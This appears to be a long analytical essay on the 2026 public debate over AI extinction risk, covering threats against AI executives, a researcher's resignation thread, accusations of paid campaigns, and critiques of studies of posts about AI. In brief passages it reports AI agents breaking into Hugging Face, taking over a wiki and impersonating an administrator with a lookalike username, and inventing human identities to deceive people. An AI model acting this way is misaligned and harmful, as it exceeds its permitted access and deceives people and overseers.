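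Even if attacks rose after warnings did, that would not show that the warnings caused them, because AI's other effects have grown at the same time. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. People usually object to data centres because of noise and electricity bills.

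Krishnan's argument would also apply to his allies. Marc Andreessen has called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If someone attacked a regulator for slowing AI down, accelerationists would presumably say that Andreessen had made an argument and that the attacker was responsible. Safety advocates can say the same about their warnings.

How much blame the warnings deserve depends largely on how likely extinction is, which the two sides already disagreed about and Krishnan assumed an answer to in his post. If the warnings are true, a small risk that an unstable listener turns violent is a poor reason to stop giving them, since governments can't prevent a disaster that nobody will describe, but if they are badly exaggerated, they bring little benefit to justify that risk.

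Violence wouldn't necessarily help even if the warnings are true. If OpenAI's chief executive were killed, the company would carry on under someone else, its competitors would carry on too, and legislators would become less willing to meet people who ask for a pause. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that violent fringes have sometimes made the moderates in a movement look more credible, but PauseAI fears that violence would make them look less credible.

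Safety advocates can still take more care with their warnings by stating their uncertainty and not calling particular executives murderers. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community but said that preventing radicalization must be "an active, ongoing effort". Moderation helps only up to a point. Both groups told Moreno-Gama that calls for violence would get him banned, but a person who goes silent on one forum may plan alone. PauseAI argues that this is more likely when frightened people have no peaceful way to act.

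### Threats to company staff

Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it and said he needed to warn someone that the executive was "going to be killed." Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe the incident, based on records they saw, in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report of July 15. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children as punishment for what he said was a theft of his work.

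Lin (2026) adds in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that in June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported the user to the police, and he later said he had been joking. The known motives for these threats are a refund demand and a grievance about stolen work, and none of the reports connects the threats to fear of extinction.

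The Journal also quoted the security firm Liferaft, which found that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Liferaft has a commercial interest in such threats, and the rise could have been from 10 to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. The period also includes the weeks after the attack on Altman's home, when more people would have been posting about violence. The concern predates this rise, as Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024.

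Protecting staff can also put pressure on peaceful critics. In The American Prospect, Daniel Boguslaw quotes an Anthropic job advertisement that lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the global threats an analyst would investigate. He also reports that Anthropic's security staff used advance notice of a protest to route an executive around it. Avoiding a protest is reasonable, but activists who learn that a company tracks them may feel much as Calvin did when the deputy knocked. Boguslaw also objects that Anthropic reported the man with the rifle but refused to show police his messages. In a more recent case, Anthropic passed a threat against its headquarters to the FBI, and South Korean police visited the man who had typed it to Claude. They found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

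### Hostility in AI communities on Reddit

The largest count of hostile posts about AI covers only Reddit, not X. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) draws on 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release and June 15, 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two are for debating it, and four are large forums for AI in general.

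After removing deleted, very short and duplicate posts, the researchers had a language model label the remaining 335,000 or so. The model marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. As a check, three researchers had labelled 766 posts by hand. In that sample, they had judged 27% of the posts the model marked as toxic to be harmless, and the model missed 21% of the posts they had judged toxic.

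| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Supports AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Opposes AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Argues about AI | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| AI in general | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across the three kinds of community devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, nearly seven times the rate in the general forums. Individual communities varied so much that the differences among the three kinds could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. In the month of the dispute over AI pictures in Studio Ghibli's style, the number of posts in these communities rose by 141%, but the share that were toxic hardly changed.

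These figures are weak evidence about pile-ons, because Zhang and colleagues labelled only opening posts, not the comments below them. Toxic posts are also usually just rude. Many of the communities argue mainly about AI art. People may also behave differently on X, where opponents share a feed instead of using separate forums.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for posts about acting against the other side, and found 12 in communities that support AI and 13 in those that oppose it. They searched mostly for the names of known tools, so they probably missed many other posts. Seven of the 12 posts in pro-AI communities described harassment that AI's supporters said they had received. The other five proposed specific actions, such as reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or voting together. Outsiders rarely find such open requests on X. AI's opponents reported AI pictures as spam and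 reposted AI videos elsewhere to set off copyright detection. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI community were banning AI's supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 someone in a pro-AI community asked why it didn't have a bot like that.

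## The Coxon resignation thread of September 2026 and the reaction to it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. The first became the most widely seen post of the debate. Within three weeks, AI safety advocates and their opponents were accusing each other of running paid campaigns.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by about 2030, and that many executives play this down to the press but admit their fear in private.

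Coxon thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought no private company should take that gamble. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but he thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

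Most of these claims are about what people at two companies think, and their colleagues could confirm or deny them. The thread contains no new evidence that AI will kill anyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon named no dangerous project and shared no emails or screenshots, which left regulators with nothing specific to act on. She also faulted him for not suggesting any legislation. That criticism is a little unfair, because a temporary ban would presumably require legislation.

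Critics pointed out that Coxon had barely worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeats a report that he was there for about six weeks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, says four months but also says he joined in July, which would make it about two. So he knew much less about Anthropic than about OpenAI. But he gave up money by leaving. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

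### How far the thread spread

Coxon's first post had over 150 million views by the afternoon of September 10, less than two days after he wrote it. Growth then slowed sharply, and the total was 169 million on September 13 and 173 million on September 25. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with two earlier resignations over safety.

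| Person | Job | Date of resignation | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Worked on safeguards at Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Worked on pretraining at Anthropic | September 2026 | 173 million by September 25 |

The gap in views probably exaggerates the gap in interest. By September 13, Coxon's post had about 169 times as many views as Sharma's had in its first two days, but only about 33 times as many reposts (164,000). That is roughly one repost per 1,000 views for Coxon's post and one per 200 for Sharma's. X seems to have shown Coxon's post to many people who glanced at it and moved on.

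The view count also includes repeat views by the same person. Lichtenberg at one point counts the views as "over 100 million accounts on X", which would be most of the platform's daily users. If each viewer saw the post three times on average, 173 million views would mean about 58 million people. Other AI posts were also reaching very large audiences by then. OpenAI's post launching GPT-6 Astra had 136 million views, according to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) ("Big Anthropic scandal dug up"), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

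### What his colleagues and Amodei said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that same evening, about 83 minutes later according to the timestamps in the two posts' ID numbers. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and his colleague Samuel Marks also supported it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

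These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan. But his 10% is a personal estimate, and people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely than others to take jobs in alignment. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks staff at the leading companies are surrounded by a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement, but he admits that many of them have forecast AI's abilities better than he has.

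On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then restated the reasoning that Coxon resigned over. Amodei could reply that one company can't impose a ban on its competitors, and that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development.

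### How politicians responded

Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who in 2025 had championed the proposed ban on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

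Trump, by contrast, posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX" and rejected an international slowdown. A Pentagon account wrote "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) attributes the administration's position to fear of losing ground to China and of hurting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Effective altruists are also an easy target for a Republican administration, since about 70% of those surveyed in 2024 leaned left.

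### Why this resignation spread further

Coxon's standing can't explain much of the reaction, because Leike and Geoffrey Hinton were both more senior and neither caused anything like it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and later won a Nobel Prize.

In paddo's view, the thread spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it, whereas colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Hubinger's quick reply fits this explanation. But in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. This much larger show of agreement received far less public attention.

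Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Public opinion turned against the centres in polls in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's warning was fading. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resent an industry may be readier to believe that it endangers them. However, someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill without having an opinion on extinction, and nobody has shown that the people angry about data centres were the ones who spread the thread.

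The summer's incidents were more relevant to Coxon's warning. Forlini and Lambert both think the break-in at Hugging Face made people more willing to listen. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One of them imitated an administrator by replacing an "e" in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. That story came out days before Coxon resigned. In another incident, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people. Moody objects to calling any of this "rogue" behaviour, because the word attributes human motives to software.

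Coxon also had publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy quoted him within 15 minutes of the thread. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Changes at X may also have helped. The company had replaced its ranking model after Leike's resignation, and its new payments to creators, which can reward quote posts, began on September 8.

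Nearly all of these conditions arose after Leike's resignation, and most after Sharma's, so comparing the three resignations can't show which condition mattered most.

### Why 173 million views are not evidence

Once a post starts to spread, its popularity can keep it spreading. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People who hear a claim often find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. Lichtenberg applies the idea to Coxon and notes that it works equally well for true and false claims.

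The related idea of an information cascade explains how even sensible people can copy one another. Suppose each reader has a private hunch about a claim, and hunches are right two times in three. If the first two readers endorse the claim because of their hunches, a third whose hunch is against it should endorse it anyway, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the claim is false, both of the first hunches will be wrong one time in nine.

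Many X users repost things they doubt, and most people who shared Coxon's thread had no independent way to judge the risk of extinction. They would presumably have shared it just as eagerly if the true risk were one in a million as if it were one in ten, so the thread's reach should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Its reach does show that many people saw the claim, which matters to a politician deciding whether to talk about it.

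### The accusation that Coxon had help

Opponents soon argued that the resignation was a publicity operation. One was Ben Goertzel, who has a stake in the argument because he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he first took the story at face value, then concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organized network of people worried about AI before joining either company. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

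If Goertzel is right about the history, the resignation is weaker evidence of what Coxon saw at work than a sudden change of mind would be. But Coxon doesn't describe a change of mind in his thread. He could only learn what his colleagues said in private by working with them, and some of them publicly backed him.

On September 25 the conservative site RedState published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), which says Coxon had denied having outside help before new reporting revealed that a PR firm was involved. If so, readers have reason to distrust his account of how the thread came about, but this doesn't affect what Hubinger and the others said.

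Lambert thinks Coxon probably also told safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the thread, which he considers normal. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved seems to have expected such a response. Safety advocates had been openly practising their public messaging. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Bay Area gathering where Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022, joined a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

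### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston made the opposite accusation the same day in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

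Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the industry, its political allies and the White House had produced and amplified much of the criticism. He named the political groups Innovation Council Action and Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which he says has ties to Innovation Council Action and the White House. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger", and some left-wing commentators who dismiss safety fears as hype.

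Johnston is an advocate himself. He founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so his own side was among the targets of these posts. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

His evidence is better at showing who took part in the backlash than who caused it. He searched for attacks on safety advocates, so his sample can't show how common such attacks were among all posts about AI. A spike after Coxon's thread was also to be expected. If a group goes from 5 attacking posts a day to 40 in a week when all posts about AI risk rise eightfold, a chart of its posts will show a spike even though its share of the total hasn't changed. People with similar interests also often say similar things without instructions. Marc Andreessen, for example, was calling for fewer rules years before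 Coxon resigned.

Payments and shared scripts would be stronger evidence of coordination, and some evidence of this kind exists from before September. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. *The Influence Machine* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future, used lifestyle creators whose audiences would not see who had paid for their opinions. These cases make a similar effort in September more plausible but don't prove that one took place.

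### Who pays for each side

Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They say they want rules that favour innovation, and they would also gain from lighter regulation.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent critic of safety groups, argues that a few rich donors finance the alarm about extinction, which makes a small movement look like a broad consensus of experts. Kevin Bass, an investigative blogger, made a similar case in a long post about Anthropic that drew nearly six million views and a repost from Yann LeCun. According to 爱范儿's summary, Bass argues that the same circle helps create concern about AI risk and then receives the money and authority to deal with it.

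Wang (2026) details some of these connections in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang looked at the July employees' letter, for which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, provided "organizational support". Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. His colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of donations to two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

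These links show that many people in AI safety know one another and share donors, and that Anthropic spends money on politics. They don't support Wang's claim of a "premeditated effort" to use the break-in and Coxon's resignation. Nobody in the network could have planned OpenAI's security failure, and speaking at a conference ten years earlier is not evidence of a plan. And more than 1,100 employees chose to sign the letter, regardless of who helped organize it.

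Weiss-Blatt's argument is stronger without a conspiracy. If donors mostly pay people who think extinction is likely enough to work on, the public will hear from more of those people. For example, if half of 100 experts worry about extinction, and donors pay 40 of the worried ones and 5 of the others to speak full time, journalists will think that nearly nine in ten experts are worried, even if all 45 are sincere. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future's money, and it doesn't show which experts are right in either case.

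Critics disagree about who benefits from the fear. Weiss-Blatt and Wang see money being spent to promote regulation, but Tenbarge writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In October, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, in the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, raised similar questions about the industry's own part in the alarm.

Donors and companies are also hard to separate. Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. People who want AI development to slow down may therefore get more money if investors expect it to go well. Williams (2026) criticizes these ties from the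 safety side in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, and wants people with fewer ties to AI companies to lead the opposition.

### The autumn after the thread

Public concern rose after the thread. Johnston reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public had grown more in one week of September than in the previous year. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The attacks on effective altruism evidently didn't prevent the rise in concern, but the polls can't show whether it would have been larger without them.

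In September, Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced his bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Both sides spent money on the November midterm elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the safety side's spending in October. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer, whose publisher also funds journalism about AI, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and the pro-safety ones well. It thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump, who had called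 the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, would still have to sign any such law.

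## What studies of posts about AI have measured

Since at least 2017, people have collected posts about AI and sorted them by mood, topic or author. Tyler Johnston's count of attacks on safety advocates is one example. These studies are fairly informative about who posted and on what subjects, but much less informative about which arguments spread and why.

### Posts from before ChatGPT

*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) compared experts with other people who tweeted about AI. The general group was about 33,000 users who had posted hashtags such as #ai or #bigdata in February 2017. To find experts, the researchers started with 100 they knew of and searched the accounts those people followed for profiles with words like "researcher". This produced a list of 9,851. A program counted the emotional words in each group's tweets.

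Experts used more positive and more negative words than the general group, but their balance was more favourable. They scored 3.25 on positive words and 0.60 on negative ones, compared with 0.82 and 0.248 for the general group. The experts' positive score was more than five times their negative one, while the general group's was about three times. It is therefore misleading to conclude, as the paper does, that experts were optimistic about AI but more negative than everyone else.

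The claim that experts' tweets spread faster is less reliable still. The paper reports that 72% of them were retweeted at least once but that the median number of retweets was zero, which can't be true if most had at least one. An earlier draft of *Tweeting AI* (2017) said that experts' tweets spread less.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) used a much smaller sample, 300 tweets from April and May 2019, but a researcher read them all. Eight were about existential risk, seven about oppression and discrimination, and six about economic inequality. The first two subjects were about equally rare then, before their advocates fought over attention in 2023. Because the sample was so small, the true share of AI tweets about existential risk could easily have been 2% or 9%.

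Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, collected 539,743 English tweets from 2015 to 2022 with hashtags such as #EthicalAI. They used language models to summarize the tweets in short phrases and group these into a hierarchy, with 64 topics at its most detailed level. The researchers wanted to learn what the general public thought, but people who use such hashtags are probably already interested in the field. The sample would leave out someone who complained about a biased hiring program without using one of these hashtags.

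To trace how the discussion changed, Wei and colleagues picked a starting keyword and, for each year, found the five keywords closest to it in meaning. This method follows one theme well but can easily miss a new concern that has little to do with that theme.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 1.39 million tweets, posted by verified accounts between January 2018 and April 2023, with newspaper articles and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It found three recurring debates. The first, about method, is whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as systems grow. The second is whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind. The third is about morality, particularly whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Accelerationists and safety advocates argue mostly about the third, but people's answers to the first two may affect how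 dangerous they expect AI to be. The study doesn't measure how many people held each view, and its verified accounts were not a representative sample of Twitter users.

### Whose work predicts their opinion of ChatGPT

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examines 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the two months after its release. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled each tweet as favourable, neutral or hostile, and 87% of the labels were right in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The model also guessed users' jobs from their profiles, and the researchers then looked up how much mathematics, programming and writing each job requires.

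About 31% of the tweets were favourable and 18% hostile. People whose jobs require more mathematics were more favourable. Each extra point on the study's scale raised the odds of a favourable tweet rather than a neutral one by about 9% and cut the odds of a hostile one by about 6%. Each extra point for how much writing a job requires cut the odds of a favourable tweet by about 10%. People in programming jobs also joined the discussion earlier, and those in writing jobs later. One wave of hostility came in December 2022, when a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors objected.

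These differences fit the idea that people judge AI partly by how it might affect their work, but the differences are too small to predict any one person's opinion. The model could identify a job for only 31% of users.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that discussion of ChatGPT became more critical because sceptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. For example, if 40 of 100 people posting are favourable and another 100 join, of whom only 20 are favourable, the favourable share falls from 40% to 30% without anyone changing their mind. In the data, people who joined later were less favourable. But the supporting analysis gives each user a single average score for the whole period, so it could miss early posters who became less favourable over time.

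Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, compared tweets about ChatGPT from before and after the March 2023 pause letter. They used software to score how positive or negative each tweet's language was, and tracked chosen keywords to see how the discussion shifted. Such scores can't show which side a tweet takes, because angry tweets for and against the pause can get the same score. Jess and Bayhan also left out quote posts, since an added comment can reverse the meaning of the original. This simplified the analysis but excluded one of the main ways people attack each other on the platform.

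### Five clusters of accounts

A fellow on a programme about using AI to improve human reasoning carried out the 2025 analysis that sorted about 740 accounts into five clusters. He began with about 50 accounts that he considered good sources on AI, and used follower data to find others that people in this network followed. He then collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each account, about 400,000 in all. An AI model summarized each person's views, and software grouped the summaries.

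| Cluster | Main belief |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe |
| High p(doom) | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, so development must stop |
| Frontier capability maximizers | Larger systems lead to human-level AI, and safety can be worked out along the way |
| Open-source democratizers | A few closed companies controlling AI is the greater danger |
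| Paradigm sceptics | Current methods won't lead to human-level AI, and present harms deserve more attention |

The analysis usefully separates two kinds of safety advocate that opponents tend to lump together, but it groups AI ethics researchers with people who merely doubt that progress will continue. The choice of the first 50 accounts also affected all the later results, and the analysis left out anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which would exclude Sam Altman and Yann LeCun. It is better seen as a map of one well-connected community than of everyone who argues about AI on X.

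For a companion study, a collaborator compared Bluesky and Truth Social, as stand-ins for the political left and right. GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each network. According to the write-up, 64% of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that in the chart, 64% of Bluesky's claims were "somewhat negative" and 15% were "very negative", a smaller share than on Truth Social.

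The researchers welcomed the correction and called the work exploratory and "fairly low-effort". They were more confident that Bluesky had very few pro-AI posts, because a manual search had found hardly any. They also warned that GPT-5 sometimes took jokes and sarcasm literally.

### Does opinion about AI follow party lines?

Bluesky and Truth Social attract people with strong political views, so they may exaggerate the difference between left and right. In a June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The figure for Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021, while the figure for Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023.

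In the daily survey behind *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. The later surveys are consistent with this explanation. By February 2026, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

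Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans viewed the companies about equally favourably in 2024, but that Democrats had since become much less favourable and Republicans more favourable. The head of the polling firm told Axios (2026) that Anthropic, which was then suing the Trump administration, was the exception.

The partisan split is clearest among politicians. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* classified nearly 70% of Republicans in Congress as generally positive and nearly 60% of Democrats as generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

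Two thirds of Americans, including similar shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little about AI, according to a survey of 1,330 adults covered in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Republican politicians' messages about data centres turned negative in early 2026, as Democrats' already were, according to a Washington Post analysis of newsletters and social media posts that FlowingData summarizes. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) also describes disagreements on AI between centrist and progressive Democrats.

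People's political party seems to predict how they feel about AI companies and the officials who oversee them better than it predicts whether they want AI regulated. The findings from experiments on partisan posts in X's feed may therefore apply fairly well to posts attacking Anthropic or David Sacks, but less well to posts about the likelihood of human extinction.

### Do executives get more attention than critics?

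Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, tried to measure which side of the argument over AI and jobs gets more attention. He chose ten accounts of executives, investors and AI researchers who mostly present AI as an opportunity, and ten accounts that stress the harm to workers. The data come from one week in May 2026. Each post's score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus 1.5 times its quote posts.

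An initial search for phrases such as "AI took my job" found no significant difference between the sides. Bose then used 96 posts from the chosen accounts, and those from the optimistic side scored 3.12 times as high on average. To allow for their larger audiences, he divided each score by the natural logarithm of the account's follower count, which reduced the ratio to 2.69. He concluded that follower counts alone did not explain the gap.

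But the logarithm hardly corrects for followers at all. The average was 6,747,541 followers on the optimistic side and 725,000 on the other, a ratio of 9.3. The logarithms of those numbers are 15.72 and 13.49, a ratio of only 1.17. The result depends almost entirely on this choice, as the table shows. (The last two rows are rough calculations from the average follower counts.)

| Score divided by | Optimistic side's score relative to the other |
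|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.12 |
| Logarithm of followers | 2.69 |
| Square root of followers | About 1.02 |
| Followers | About 0.34 |

If engagement grows with the square root of an account's followers, the advantage disappears. If it grows in proportion to followers, the workers' side does about three times as well. Proportional growth is unlikely, since large accounts usually get less engagement per follower, but the study provides no good way to choose between the other assumptions.

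A more basic problem is that the main result seems to compare two famous executives, Google's Sundar Pichai and Altman, with one technology journalist, Trung Phan. The ten accounts on the workers' side average about 311,000 followers, so 725,000 can't be the average for all of them. It is exactly the follower count Bose lists for Phan. The other average is exactly what 49 posts by Pichai and 12 by Altman would produce. Bose writes that these three were the only accounts in the sample with more than 300,000 followers.

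This makes the p-value (0.000003) meaningless as evidence about the two sides, because its calculation treats 96 posts by about three people as 96 independent observations. About a fifth of the posts were reposts of other people's material. When Bose controlled for followers in a regression, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and a similar comparison on Reddit found no significant difference. The study can't show that X favours what chief executives say, though they may well get more attention than laid-off workers. A fairer test would compare many accounts with similar follower counts.

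### What experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists to find the premises behind each disagreement. It used transcripts of long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, rather than posts. AI models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values.

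On existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts. These results support the view of Bristow and colleagues that many quarrels between ethics researchers and safety advocates come from different expectations about whether AI will escape human control.

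Arguments on the podcast typically needed five premises. LeCun argues, for example, that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks spam. He adds that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he posted only his conclusion, "AI doom is overblown," a critic would not know which premise to question and might attack him instead.

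Short posts are only part of the problem, since even in these interviews 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The AI models had to infer those premises, and people checked the extracted arguments of only thirty speakers. The podcast's host chose the guests, who may be more interested in technical questions than the people who argue on X are.

### What counting posts misses

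The largest collections of posts are mostly old. Anthis and colleagues' collection of tweets ends on April 20, 2023, because Twitter closed the access they had relied on, and Bose could afford only a week of data. Studies of more recent disputes therefore tend to be small or limited to a particular group. GrokSet, for example, is large and recent but includes only threads in which Grok replied.

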